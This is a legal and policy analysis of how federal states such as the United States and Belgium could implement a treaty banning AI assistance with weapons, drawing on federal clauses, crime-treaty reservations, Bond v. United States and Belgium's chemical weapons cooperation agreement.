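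The AI convention is not yet evidence that flexibility attracts members. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that an earlier committee saw advantages in a framework convention, which sets broad principles, partly because governments would be more willing to accept it. She finds that the drafters lowered protection during the negotiations. Two years after the convention opened for signature, no country had ratified it. The published records do not include individual governments' positions, so it is unclear which governments wanted the federal clause or whether any would have refused to sign without it.

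### Arms control treaties do without them

None of the following arms control treaties contains a federal clause:

- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)
- the Biological Weapons Convention (1972)
- the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993)
- the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996)
- the Mine Ban Convention (1997)
- the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008)
- the Arms Trade Treaty (2013)
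- the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017)

The precedents that the Council of Europe cites for Article 33 support the same conclusion. They concern refugees, stateless people, commercial arbitration, world heritage and cybercrime, but not weapons.

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons require each party to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes". This phrase concerns how a country adopts its measures and does not excuse it from adopting them, although it resembles a federal clause. Both conventions require the prohibitions to apply throughout the country's territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids reservations to its articles, so a government cannot add a federal exception when it joins.

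Weapons treaties are stricter for good reason. A province that allows a nerve-agent factory may endanger every other party to the treaty, and anyone planning such a factory has a reason to choose that province. By contrast, a province that is slow to protect an old church doesn't make the other parties' churches any less safe.

Cybercrime treaties may be moving in the same direction. The Council of the EU (2025) lists the articles of the new UN Convention against Cybercrime that expressly allow reservations, and none of them is a federal clause. The list is not conclusive, because the convention also allows some reservations implicitly.

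For the criminal offence, a ban on weapons assistance could reasonably follow the arms control treaties, since a person in any province can ask a model for help with a weapon. There is more room for flexibility in supervising developers. A treaty could let provinces supervise them if the central government remained responsible for every developer and kept a public register of the provinces that had agreed to apply the rules. It could also adopt the Refugee Convention's right to request a statement of law and practice, and add a deadline of perhaps 60 days for the answer.

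## US reservations to crime treaties, and what reviewers made of state law

The United States has joined three treaties that require each party to make certain conduct a crime, a duty much like the prohibition in a weapons-assistance ban. They are the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime and the UN Convention against Corruption. The United States attached a federalism reservation to each when it ratified them in 2005 and 2006. Experts from other countries have since reviewed how it carries out the corruption convention, and their review also shows how foreign reviewers treat state law that a federal government offers as evidence of compliance.

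### Crimes without a federal link

Congress has no general power to punish crime. Most federal offences require a link to a federal interest, usually interstate or foreign commerce, and state law covers the rest. A contractor in Ohio who wires a bribe to an official in Nevada creates that link. If he instead gives a small cash bribe to his village's building inspector, there may be no link, and any prosecution would depend on Ohio law.

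This division creates a gap only when state law also fails to cover the conduct. Suppose the inspector goes on trial in a county court and offers a witness money to lie. The corruption convention requires every party to make that a crime. Federal law on witness tampering mainly protects federal proceedings, so state law would have to cover the bribe. If the state's statute punished threats against witnesses but not payments to them, the United States would be in breach of the convention unless it had made a reservation.

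The US reservation, which the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against corruption* reproduces in full, covers such cases. The government refers to "conceivable situations" of a "purely local character" and to a "narrow category of highly localized activity". It does not estimate how much conduct falls into that category or name any state whose law is inadequate. The administration had also used the phrase "narrow category" in 2003, when it sent the Council of Europe cybercrime convention to the Senate. Its example was again an attack on an offline personal computer.

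| | Cybercrime | Organized crime | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ratification | September 2006 | November 2005 | October 2006 |
| Basis for the reservation | The treaty's own federal clause | None in the treaty | None in the treaty |
| Law the United States relies on | Federal | Federal and state | Federal and state |
| Duties it limits | Offences, investigative powers and jurisdiction | Those covering purely local conduct | Those covering purely local conduct, and preventive measures for state and local officials |
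| Help with other countries' investigations | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The administration told the Senate that existing federal law would be enough to comply with the cybercrime treaty, a claim a treaty partner could check by reading federal statutes. For the organized crime treaty, it relied on "the existing body of federal and state law", according to the treaty document published by the U.S. Senate (2004). The Senate likewise declared that current law, "including the laws of the States", fulfilled the corruption convention. To check that, a partner might have to read the criminal codes of 50 states without knowing which provisions the United States relied on.

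The reservation to the corruption convention has a second, much broader part. The convention's chapter on prevention covers matters such as codes of conduct and hiring rules for public officials. The United States limited its duties under that chapter wherever federal law does not govern state and local officials, who greatly outnumber federal ones.

A similar reservation to a weapons-assistance ban would probably leave a small gap in the criminal offence. Someone who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a nerve agent sends the request over the internet, which gives Congress a link to interstate commerce. A person who runs a downloaded model on an offline computer to help a neighbour is a harder case, but Congress could probably reach them too if it wrote the offence broadly enough, since the computer and the model almost certainly crossed state lines. Treaty partners should therefore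 ask the United States which conduct its existing statutes do not cover, as well as what Congress has the power to prohibit.

### A limit the executive chose

The Constitution does not expressly require any of these reservations. In *Executive Federalism*, Hollis (2006) counts only three express commands about treaties in the Constitution: the federal government makes them, the courts can hear cases about them, and they override state law. Under *Missouri v. Holland*, a treaty gives Congress extra power, which it could arguably have used to punish even purely local corruption.

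Duncan Hollis, a law professor, argued in a 2006 Opinio Juris blog post, *Is Federalism Corrupting the Corruption Convention?*, that the executive was denying the full extent of its treaty power out of concern for states' rights. In its reservation to the convention, the United States promised to punish only conduct that Congress already had the power to punish. The Senate's declaration went further, stating that the country did not intend to pass any new legislation for the convention. Hollis concluded that the president and the Senate both wanted to preserve existing federal and state criminal law. He saw the three reservations as a consistent Bush administration policy.

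If Hollis is right, a later president could choose differently, and treaty partners should not assume that the Constitution compels the United States to ask for such a reservation. But presidents have political reasons to ask for one. Emery notes that a constitutional amendment requiring federalism reservations came relatively close to passing in the 1950s, and a president still needs two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. The law is also somewhat uncertain, because in *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether to narrow *Missouri v. Holland*.

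The United States had first tried to settle the matter with other governments. According to Hollis, it negotiated carefully with France and others over the form and scope of its cybercrime reservation. In August 2003, during the talks on the corruption convention, it proposed adding a note to the official negotiating record. The United Nations' *Proposals and contributions received from Governments* (2003) contains the proposed note. The draft convention required countries to act in line with the "fundamental principles" of their domestic law. Under the American note, those principles would have included federalism, and any federal country could have declared that it would carry out the chapters on prevention and criminal law in line with them. The adopted convention has no federal clause, so the United States made its reservation without one.

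### The Netherlands objects

Hollis wondered in 2006 whether other countries would treat these reservations as minor or object to them on principle. The Netherlands objected to the corruption reservation in December 2007, arguing that a reservation based on a country's federal structure leaves the extent of that country's obligations uncertain, and that governments should be prepared to change their laws to fit the treaties they join.

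The Dutch Treaty Database lists no other objection to that reservation. The convention had 192 parties by September 2025, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Signature and ratification status* page. Under the Vienna Convention, a country normally counts as having accepted a reservation if it does not object within a year. The lack of objections is weaker evidence of approval than of legal acceptance, because many governments do not examine every reservation closely.

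The objection may have had little effect. Under the usual rule, if a country objects to a reservation but still accepts the treaty relationship, the provisions in question do not apply between the two countries to the extent of the reservation. That would give the United States roughly what it wanted. The Netherlands, however, stated its understanding that the convention still applied to the United States in full. No court is likely to resolve this disagreement, because the United States also opted out of the convention's procedure for sending disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

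Governments have reacted much more strongly to Iran's vaguer reservation to the organized crime convention. When it joined in August 2025, Iran declared that it would interpret and apply the convention, including five named articles, in accordance with its domestic law. It also reserved the right to decide case by case whether to extradite suspects or assist investigations. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime* lists objections from Finland, Austria, Germany, Portugal, Switzerland, Sweden, the United States and the Netherlands in July and August 2026. The United States considered Iran's reservations so broad that they would "vitiate its obligations". Sweden cited Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, the rule on internal law.

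None of the other six European countries had objected to the American reservation to the corruption convention. The United States had described the kind of conduct it was excluding and promised that the reservation would not impair its cooperation with other parties, whereas Iran put both its domestic duties and its cooperation in doubt. Politics may also explain some of the difference. Even so, a federal country that wants other parties to accept a reservation to a weapons-assistance ban would be wise to specify exactly what conduct it is excluding and not to limit its duties to cooperate.

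### Two reviews of the corruption convention

The parties to the corruption convention set up a peer-review system in 2009. Sweden and North Macedonia reviewed the United States in the first round, which dealt with criminal law and international cooperation. UNODC's *Country Review Report of the United States of America* (2013) says the reviewers started with a questionnaire that the US government had completed, exchanged messages with its experts and spent three days in Washington in April 2011.

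In Washington, the reviewers met officials from the State Department, the Justice Department, the FBI and other federal agencies, as well as campaign groups and companies. The report's list of meetings includes no state official. The reviewers did ask how the United States could carry out the convention in a federal system, and they acknowledged that not every state criminalizes all the conduct it covers. Some states may fall short on obstruction of justice, for example.

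The reviewers nevertheless "found no evidence of gaps", though they recorded the concern that some criminal conduct might escape both federal and state law. The United States replied that there were no gaps, but also said that without its reservation it would have had to criminalize a narrow category of local conduct. Both statements can be true only if "no gaps" means no gaps in what the treaty requires after the reservation. A state can therefore leave conduct excluded by the reservation legal without putting the United States in breach.

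For bribery of public officials, the United States had much better evidence than its own assurance. Federal prosecutors charged 8,203 people with public corruption between 2003 and 2009 and obtained 7,149 convictions. Most of the Justice Department's corruption cases were against state and local officials, and the department had recently convicted two former state governors of bribery offences. These figures show that federal law worked inside the states, but not how the states applied their own laws or whether any state's law on obstructing justice fell short.

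State law mattered more for bribery between private companies, which the convention encourages but does not require countries to criminalize. The United States reported that 38 states explicitly prohibited it. Some of the others relied on general fraud statutes, and where it was not a crime, laws on unfair trade practices often applied. Federal prosecutors could also use fraud statutes or the Travel Act, which covers crimes with an interstate element. The reviewers accepted that the United States could and did prosecute such bribery effectively, but noted that private bribery seemed to receive less attention than bribery of officials.

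The 38 states are 76% of the total, but the report's summary does not list them, and it does not give the amount of business in the other 12 or the number of cases each state brings. Counting states or provinces would have the same weakness in a federation where all the AI developers have their offices in one of them.

Only one of the main recommendations mentioned state law. It concerned money laundering, which is a crime only if the money comes from one of a list of other crimes, called predicate offences. The reviewers advised the United States to keep widening this list in federal legislation and, where necessary, in state laws. Congress could widen the federal list, but the federal government could only encourage state legislatures to widen theirs.

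The United Nations' *Executive summary* (2023) states, without giving a reason, that the second round of review, which covered prevention and the recovery of stolen assets, examined measures "at the federal level only". The review therefore left out many of the state and local measures that the American reservation also excluded.

The reviewers found weaknesses in the institutions they did examine. When they visited, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears complaints from federal whistleblowers, had no members and so could not decide cases normally. They also noted that the code of conduct for federal judges did not apply to the Supreme Court. A state ethics board could also have had no members without the reviewers finding out, so the lack of criticism of the states in their summary is not evidence that the states prevent corruption well.

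Reviewers for a weapons-assistance ban could avoid this problem without visiting all 50 states. To check the criminal offence, they could ask for a table of federal and state statutes and test it against a few hypothetical crimes. To check the supervision of developers, they could go to Sacramento and question California's attorney general and the officials who receive incident reports under SB 53. The treaty should give them the right to meet state officials, since a federal government organising the visit may otherwise arrange meetings only in Washington.

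### When a bad grade did not allow for federalism

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, took a different approach to a gap in state law. Its 40 Recommendations are not a treaty, so a country cannot make a federalism reservation to them. Instead, FATF publishes grades for each country and lists those with serious weaknesses, which can make banks elsewhere more cautious about dealing with them.

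One recommendation requires countries to ensure that their authorities can find out who really owns or controls a company. In the United States, people form companies under state law, and the states generally did not collect this information. The task force gave the United States its lowest grade, "non-compliant", on this recommendation in 2006 and again in 2016. In 2016 it also gave the country the lowest of four grades for how well its system worked in practice. The failure arose because the states controlled company law, but the task force did not grade the United States more leniently for that reason.

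Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. It required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial-crimes bureau, so the change did not depend on 50 state legislatures. Reporting began in January 2024, and in March the task force raised the grade on ownership to "largely compliant". The bad grades probably helped get the law passed, but Congress took more than fourteen years to act after the first one, and American police and prosecutors wanted the law for their own reasons.

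In March 2025 the Treasury removed the reporting duty for every company formed in the United States, although Congress had not amended the Act. FinCEN had originally expected about 32 million companies to report. The new rule applied only to foreign companies registered to do business in a state, well under 1% of that number. The March 2024 grade was based on the earlier rule, so it is no longer good evidence that American authorities can find out who owns an American company.

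New York had passed its own ownership law for limited liability companies, but the law borrowed key definitions from the federal Act. When the Treasury narrowed the federal rule, it became unclear whether New York's law still covered American companies. If a state AI law borrowed definitions from a federal statute, a similar federal change could make it unclear whom the state law covered, even if Congress had never preempted it.

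For a weapons-assistance ban, the episode supports grading the country as a whole while identifying which level of government caused each weakness. It also shows why a treaty body should reopen a grade when the rule it was based on changes. For example, a federal agency might exempt most developers from an AI statute that stays in place, and a treaty partner that checked only for repeal or preemption would miss the exemption.

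### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, the newest crime treaty, leaves the federalism question much as the corruption convention did. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and the United States did not sign at the ceremony. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force and does not appear to have reached that number.

It has no federal clause. Its article on implementation requires each party to act in accordance with the "fundamental principles of its domestic law", the same phrase that the United States wanted to define in 2003. If the United States joined, it could argue that federalism is one of those principles, or make another reservation like the one to the corruption convention. Like the AI convention, the treaty has no counterpart to Article 41(2) of the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which limits such reservations,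 so other parties would have to object within a year if they thought the reservation too broad.

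## The Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States: Bond v. United States

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the United States could not limit its duties as it later did under the three crime treaties. Congress enforced the ban through a single federal crime that applied nationwide. In Bond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court read that crime narrowly to protect the states' control over local offences, and said that state law could punish anything else the treaty covered.

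### A statute in the treaty's own words

Article VII(1) of the convention requires each party to adopt the measures needed to implement it, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Each party must prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing anything the convention forbids the country itself to do, and must impose criminal penalties for violations. The forbidden acts include making, keeping, transferring and using chemical weapons, and helping anyone else to do so. Parties must therefore already criminalize assistance with chemical weapons, whether or not the helper uses AI.

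The convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. The definition includes any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose such as industry, farming, research or medicine. Chlorine sold for cleaning swimming pools, for example, becomes a chemical weapon if someone buys it to gas people. The definition covers poisons not yet invented, but it also covers many ordinary products.

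The United States signed the convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997 (Kloster, 2013, *Bond v. United States*). Presidents normally ratify a non-self-executing treaty only after Congress has passed the implementing law, according to Bettauer (2014) in *Supreme Court Limits Holding in Bond, Not Reaching Constitutional Treaty Implementation Authority*. Congress did not pass the law for this convention until October 1998, about eighteen months after the convention entered into force.

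The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act created the crime in Section 229 of the federal criminal code. The Act copies the treaty's definitions almost word for word, applies to everyone in the United States and to Americans abroad, and also punishes those who assist in the crime. The sentence can be a prison term of any length, or life imprisonment or death if a victim dies. A treaty partner comparing the two texts would have found a close match without reading any state's laws.

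### Twenty-four visits and a burned thumb

According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bond v. United States* (2014), Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic-based compound from her employer and bought potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs, on Amazon. Over about seven months, she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob. Both chemicals can kill in high enough doses, but nobody disputed that Bond wanted only to give Haynes a rash. Haynes noticed the powder every time but one. That time, she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water.

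Haynes repeatedly called the local police, who took no action and eventually told her to call the post office. Postal inspectors installed cameras and filmed Bond stealing an envelope and putting potassium dichromate in the muffler of Haynes's car. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. Pennsylvania charged her only with a minor offence over harassing calls and letters. She pleaded guilty in the federal case but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

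She argued that Section 229 violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. An appeals court ruled that she had no standing, meaning no right to raise that argument. In *Bond v. United States* (2011), the first of two Supreme Court rulings in the case, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a unanimous Court that she did have standing, but he did not say whether her argument was correct. Anyone prosecuted under a treaty's implementing law can therefore challenge that law on federalism grounds, even if no state objects.

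The appeals court then upheld her conviction. It conceded that the government's reading could make the chemicals in every American kitchen count as chemical weapons, but it did not accept that trying to hurt Haynes was a "peaceful" purpose.

### The majority narrows the crime

In 2014 all nine justices voted to reverse. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, began with the rule that courts should look for a clear sign that Congress meant to upset the usual balance between federal and state power before reading a federal statute to do so. Punishing local crime is perhaps the clearest example of a power that belongs to the states.

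The majority found no such sign in Section 229. It considered the statute ambiguous because its definition of "chemical weapon" reached much further than the term's ordinary meaning. Under the government's reading, a parent who thought of killing the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. The majority therefore read the statute as not covering Bond's assault.

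The majority doubted that the convention covered a case like Bond's, but did not decide. It reasoned that even if the convention did apply, Congress could leave purely local crimes to the states, because the convention is "agnostic between enforcement at the state versus federal level". Pennsylvania's laws on assault, reckless endangerment and harassment would probably have covered Bond's conduct.

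Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered what Bond did, and two colleagues agreed. He asked whether Congress would now have to end its definitions with "and we really mean it". He also predicted that courts would strike down the narrowed statute as too vague, because people could no longer tell which uses of a harmful chemical it prohibited.

Opinio Juris' *Silences in the Bond Case* (2014) criticizes the majority for not considering whether courts should read a statute that implements a treaty differently from an ordinary one. The omission is serious because when Congress copies a treaty's broad definition, it most likely wants to meet the whole obligation. American courts also usually try to avoid reading an ambiguous statute in a way that would put the country in breach of international law. The majority did not have to address that risk because it assumed that state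 law would fill any gap.

### *Missouri v. Holland* survives

The three justices who thought the statute covered Bond had to decide whether Congress had the power to pass it. The government had given up its argument that the law regulated interstate commerce, so it relied on *Missouri v. Holland*, the 1920 case about migratory birds. The Supreme Court held in that case that Congress may pass whatever law is needed to carry out a valid treaty.

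Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have abandoned that rule. The Constitution lets Congress pass laws to help the president "make" treaties. Scalia took this to cover paying negotiators but not carrying out a treaty, for which Congress would need one of its other powers. Otherwise, he wrote, Congress was "only one treaty away from acquiring a general police power". He gave the example of a treaty with Latvia being used to overcome a ruling against a federal ban on guns near schools.

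Posner, in *Bond v. United States*, replies that no such treaty with Latvia exists, because countries have no reason to make treaties about each other's purely internal affairs. He adds that Scalia named no real treaty made to escape constitutional limits. The bird treaty in *Holland* may be one. Kloster, who wanted the Court to limit *Holland*, cites evidence that the United States negotiated the treaty after federal district courts held that Congress could not regulate hunting of the birds. But the birds crossed the Canadian border, so even this treaty dealt with a real international problem.

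Thomas argued separately that the president and Senate can make treaties only about dealings between nations, not about purely domestic matters. Justice Samuel Alito agreed. He accepted that controlling true chemical weapons is a proper subject for a treaty, but thought any duty to punish an assault like Bond's went beyond the treaty power. On his view, the United States could have promised other countries a law that the treaty power did not allow Congress to pass.

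Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, points out that only three justices would have limited the subjects of treaties, and only two would have adopted Scalia's reading of Congress's power to carry them out. The six in the majority left *Holland* in place without endorsing it. Brenner-Beck (2014), in *Federalism and the Treaty Power*, notes that no court had struck down a treaty's implementing statute for intruding on the states. Several members of the 2014 Court have since left, so these counts are weak evidence of how the justices would vote now.

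### Was Pennsylvania's law evidence of compliance?

The majority treated Pennsylvania's decision not to prosecute Bond for assault as a strength of the federal system. Prosecutors must weigh the evidence, the cost and the public interest, and Pennsylvania had apparently concluded that she did not belong in prison for a chemical weapons offence. The majority saw nothing in the convention that clearly took this choice away from the state.

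This is a reasonable reading of Article VII(1). The article requires a party to prohibit the conduct and provide penalties, but not to prosecute every violation. An assault law can meet that duty even if it never mentions chemical weapons. Pennsylvania also had a law against using weapons of mass destruction, including chemical agents, and its authorities apparently decided that this law did not cover Bond either.

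The law alone does not show whether Pennsylvania restrains poisoners. The state may have charged Bond only over the calls and letters because it carefully judged the assaults to be trivial, or because the police, who ignored Haynes's complaints until federal inspectors caught Bond on film, were indifferent. The law would be the same either way. To show that the state does enforce its laws against poisoners, the majority cited two newspaper reports, one about a woman charged with giving her husband and daughter burritos laced with medication and one about a man poisoned with eye drops. Such reports are the right kind of evidence, but two are very few. The majority also said that every other state's laws were sufficient to prosecute Bond, but it did not go through them.

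The majority's argument has another weakness. The convention prohibits possessing a chemical weapon as well as using one, and prosecutors had charged Bond with both, but state assault laws mainly punish attacks and attempted attacks. The table shows roughly who has been able to punish what since the ruling.

| Conduct without a permitted purpose | Section 229 after *Bond* | State law |
|---|---|---|
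| Spreading an irritant on a rival's door | No | Assault and similar offences |
| Keeping the irritant at home to use on her later | Probably not | Often nothing until the person attempts an attack |
| Setting off a chlorine bomb that empties a neighbourhood | Yes | Assault, and in some states weapons offences |
| Keeping enough cyanide to kill 450 people | Yes | Varies by state |

The last two rows come from earlier prosecutions that the Supreme Court contrasted with Bond's. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in the chlorine case, which suggests that the narrowed statute still covers dangerous conduct within one neighbourhood. If the treaty covers the irritant kept at home, however, keeping it might not be a crime under either federal or state law. A treaty partner could discover this only by comparing Section 229 with state law for each prohibited act.

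Bettauer, a former deputy legal adviser at the State Department, worries that leaving important parts of treaty compliance to fifty states could make the United States "a less reliable international treaty partner". He sees *Bond* as part of a wider pattern that includes federalism reservations and *Medellín v. Texas*, a case about consular rights in which the Supreme Court also left compliance to the states. He asks, for example, whether courts would now exclude a purely local kidnapping from the law that implements the international convention against hostage-taking. An earlier constitutional challenge to that law had failed.

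One reply is that the convention was never aimed at people like Bond. Its negotiators were responding to Iraq's use of mustard gas and nerve agents, and to fears of terrorism. The government's lawyer conceded that nobody would expect an international incident over whether Bond was prosecuted. Posner also doubts that the federal government joined the convention to punish people who attack each other with household chemicals.

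The reply is persuasive about Bond but does not settle the general problem. The treaty's text has no exception for small attacks, and an American court cannot add one that binds other countries. Bettauer himself expects little trouble for this convention, because local prosecutors want to punish poisoners and federal prosecutors will probably step in when many people are at risk. His worry is more serious when a state has little interest of its own in enforcing a treaty. A state prosecutor has a reason to help a poisoning victim who lives nearby, but less reason to spend money prosecuting a resident who uses AI to help attack a hospital in another country.

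### Inspectors and search warrants

Article VII(1) refers to constitutional processes in general terms, but the convention's Verification Annex is more specific about what a constitution may limit. A party that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, including a private one. The inspected country must let the inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

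Under Part X, paragraph 41 of the annex, the country must allow as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches and seizures. It may not use those obligations to hide a violation. If it gives less than full access, paragraph 42 requires it to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

The provision suits the United States because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Under the 1998 act, federal officials first ask the owner for consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection of a declared chemical plant, officials can seek an administrative warrant. They must show that the plant falls under the inspection rules, but they don't need evidence of a crime. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant,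 which requires probable cause and a specific description of the place.

Suppose another country requests a challenge inspection of a warehouse in Ohio but will not reveal the intelligence behind its suspicion. A judge might find no probable cause and refuse to issue a warrant. The United States would not necessarily be in breach of the treaty, but it would have to offer other evidence that it is complying, such as shipping records or samples taken outside the fence. No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well this compromise would work.

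The 1998 act also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention allows a country to protect secrets during an inspection, for instance by covering equipment, but not to turn inspectors away. If a president used this power, the United States could comply with the act while breaking the treaty.

Paragraph 41 protects owners from unlawful searches and does not mention the division of power between federal and state governments. The United States could cite the warehouse owner's constitutional rights to explain limited access, but could not use this paragraph to argue that Ohio controls warehouses. A weapons-assistance ban could make the same distinction for AI developers. It should also copy the duty to offer other evidence, since a developer might refuse to let foreign inspectors test an unreleased model. Congress could specify which developers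 face routine inspections, so that a judge could issue an administrative warrant even if no one suspected a crime.

### If Congress copied an AI treaty

No court has ruled on a federal statute against AI weapons assistance, so we can only infer how *Bond* would apply to one. Suppose a treaty required its parties to prohibit AI help with a "cyberattack", defined as any unauthorised access to a computer, and Congress copied the definition. A man in Ohio asks a chatbot how to get into his sister's laptop and reads her diary. The statute's wording covers him, but a court could reason that few people would call this a cyberattack, that Ohio can punish him, and that Congress did not clearly indicate that it wanted to make family disputes a federal matter.

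The Bond decision would probably not prevent the ban's most important applications. The majority said that nothing in its opinion would disrupt federal prosecution of assassination, terrorism or acts that could cause mass suffering. Asking a model how to make a nerve agent for use on a subway clearly belongs in that group. The case is harder if a woman asks a chatbot which garden chemical would kill her husband. The crime is more serious than Bond's, but it has one victim, and the states routinely prosecute murder.

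Congress could reduce the uncertainty by stating expressly that the crime covers local conduct and by giving the crime a name that fits its definition. "Weapon of mass destruction" would be a risky name, because the existing federal definition includes an ordinary grenade. A treaty could also set a minimum level of harm, so that countries don't have to promise to punish trivial cases.

Congress could also require prosecutors to prove a link to interstate commerce, such as the use of an online model. This would base the statute on Congress's power over interstate commerce, which the government had given up as an argument in Bond's case. The federal computer-crime statute already does something similar by covering computers used in interstate commerce or communication. Courts could still read a statute with this requirement narrowly. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held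 that the federal arson statute, which required such a link, did not cover an ordinary family home.

A statute based on Congress's commerce power would depend much less on *Missouri v. Holland*. Warshawsky (2024), in *Federalism Constraints on the Treaty Power*, doubts that Congress could ban the possession of toxic chemicals without a treaty, partly because such chemicals do not move between states as migratory birds do. This argument is debatable even for chemicals, since Bond bought one of hers online, and it is weak for commercial AI models.

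*Bond* is also less of a threat to a federal law on supervising developers. The majority was protecting the states' traditional role in punishing local crime, and requiring a company to test a model it sells nationwide has little to do with that role.

The text of a federal statute would not be enough to show a treaty body that the United States has made the required conduct a crime. Section 229 had matched the convention's definitions for sixteen years when the Supreme Court read it more narrowly, although Congress had not changed the text. After a ruling like *Bond*, the United States should have to report the change in scope, identify the state offences that cover the excluded conduct and say how often prosecutors use them.

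## Belgium: weapons controls divided among regions

Article VII(5) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to inform the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted to implement the treaty. The article does not mention court rulings, so the United States could arguably satisfy it without reporting *Bond*. Belgium, by contrast, needed the consent of four parliaments before it could report a complete implementing law, because its federal government shares control of chemicals and arms exports with the regions of Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels.

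### What the OPCW counts

By 31 July 2025, 166 of the convention's 193 parties had reported implementing legislation, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). In 2013 the parties agreed on seven "initial measures" that every country needs, even one with no chemical industry. Its legislation must:

- define the convention's terms
- control the chemicals that the convention lists, including imports and exports
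- prohibit the activities that the convention forbids
- set penalties
- apply those penalties to offences committed abroad
- allow the government to issue detailed regulations
- establish a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW

The legislation of 130 countries covers all seven measures, and that of another 36 covers some. The remaining 27 either have no legislation or have not reported any to the OPCW. Only nine of those 27 answered the OPCW's 2025 request for an update.

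These figures depend on what governments report about themselves. In 2025, 57 countries did not answer, and the OPCW generally left their status unchanged. Some that did answer described less complete laws than in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. Its staff can best check a government's description against the text of the law, but only 159 countries have supplied any of their texts.

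None of the seven measures concerns whether legislation applies in every part of a country, so the OPCW might count a country as having complete legislation even if one of its regions had none.

The OPCW's online compendium collects laws from countries that have reported comprehensive legislation. Australia, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States list only national laws there, although the United States has relied on state law to punish minor attacks since *Bond*.

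Belgium's only entry is a federal law of 4 June 2007 approving a cooperation agreement between the federal state and the three regions. The bill in the Kamer van Volksvertegenwoordigers' *Wetsontwerp houdende instemming met het Samenwerkingsakkoord van 2 maart 2007* (2007) has two short articles, one identifying the parliamentary procedure and the other giving assent to the agreement. A treaty partner looking for the prohibitions and penalties has to read the agreement itself.

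### Who does what

The federal cabinet chose an agreement because the convention covers subjects that belong to both levels of government, according to news.belgium.be's *Armes chimiques* (2007). The regions have wide powers over the economy and exports of strategic goods, while the federal government controls defence and most criminal law. The table shows how they divided the work.

| Task | Who does it |
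|---|---|
| Dealing with the OPCW and other parties | Federal foreign minister, as national authority |
| Permits to make or keep the most dangerous chemicals for research or medicine | Regions |
| Collecting declarations from chemical companies | Regions |
| Escorting OPCW inspectors at civilian plants | Regions |
| Escorting them at military sites | Federal defence minister |
| Prosecuting offences | Public prosecutors and courts |
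| Fining companies that fail to declare, if nobody prosecutes | Regions |

A 2025 memo from the Flemish government (Vlaamse Regering) explains how the system works. Suppose a plant in Antwerp makes 40 tonnes a year of a chemical on the convention's third list, which covers substances with large industrial uses. Because the plant makes more than 30 tonnes, its owner must declare the production to the Flemish strategic goods unit. Flanders sets the deadline early enough for the unit to send the figures to the national authority in time for Belgium's declaration to the OPCW.

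If the OPCW then announces an inspection, the national authority immediately convenes a committee that includes a Flemish official and a representative of the plant. Flanders assigns the inspectors an escort and gives them administrative and logistical support. The inspectors therefore meet the officials who handle the plant's declarations. The foreign experts who reviewed US anti-corruption law in Washington had no such meeting with state officials.

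The OPCW can also compare Belgium's figures with those of its trading partners. If the Netherlands reports exporting 50 tonnes of a chemical to Belgium and Belgium reports importing 30, the OPCW asks for an explanation, and the Flemish rules provide for an inquiry. This is better evidence than a declaration alone, because a false Belgian figure would go unnoticed only if the Dutch figure had the same error.

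Belgian officials must keep companies' data confidential, but this does not stop the regions from sending it to the national authority. In California, by contrast, the Office of Emergency Services can decide whether to send an incident report to Washington.

### A slow implementing law

All four Belgian parliaments approved the convention within about five months in 1996, but approving the agreement that carried it out took much longer. The dates in the table come from the Kamer van Volksvertegenwoordigers' *Wetsontwerp houdende instemming met het Samenwerkingsakkoord van 17 december 2015* (2016), a later bill to amend the agreement.

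| Parliament | Assent to the convention | Assent to the cooperation agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels | July 1996 | July 2007 |
| Flanders | October 1996 | July 2008 |
| Wallonia | December 1996 | March 2008 |
| Federal | December 1996 | June 2007 |

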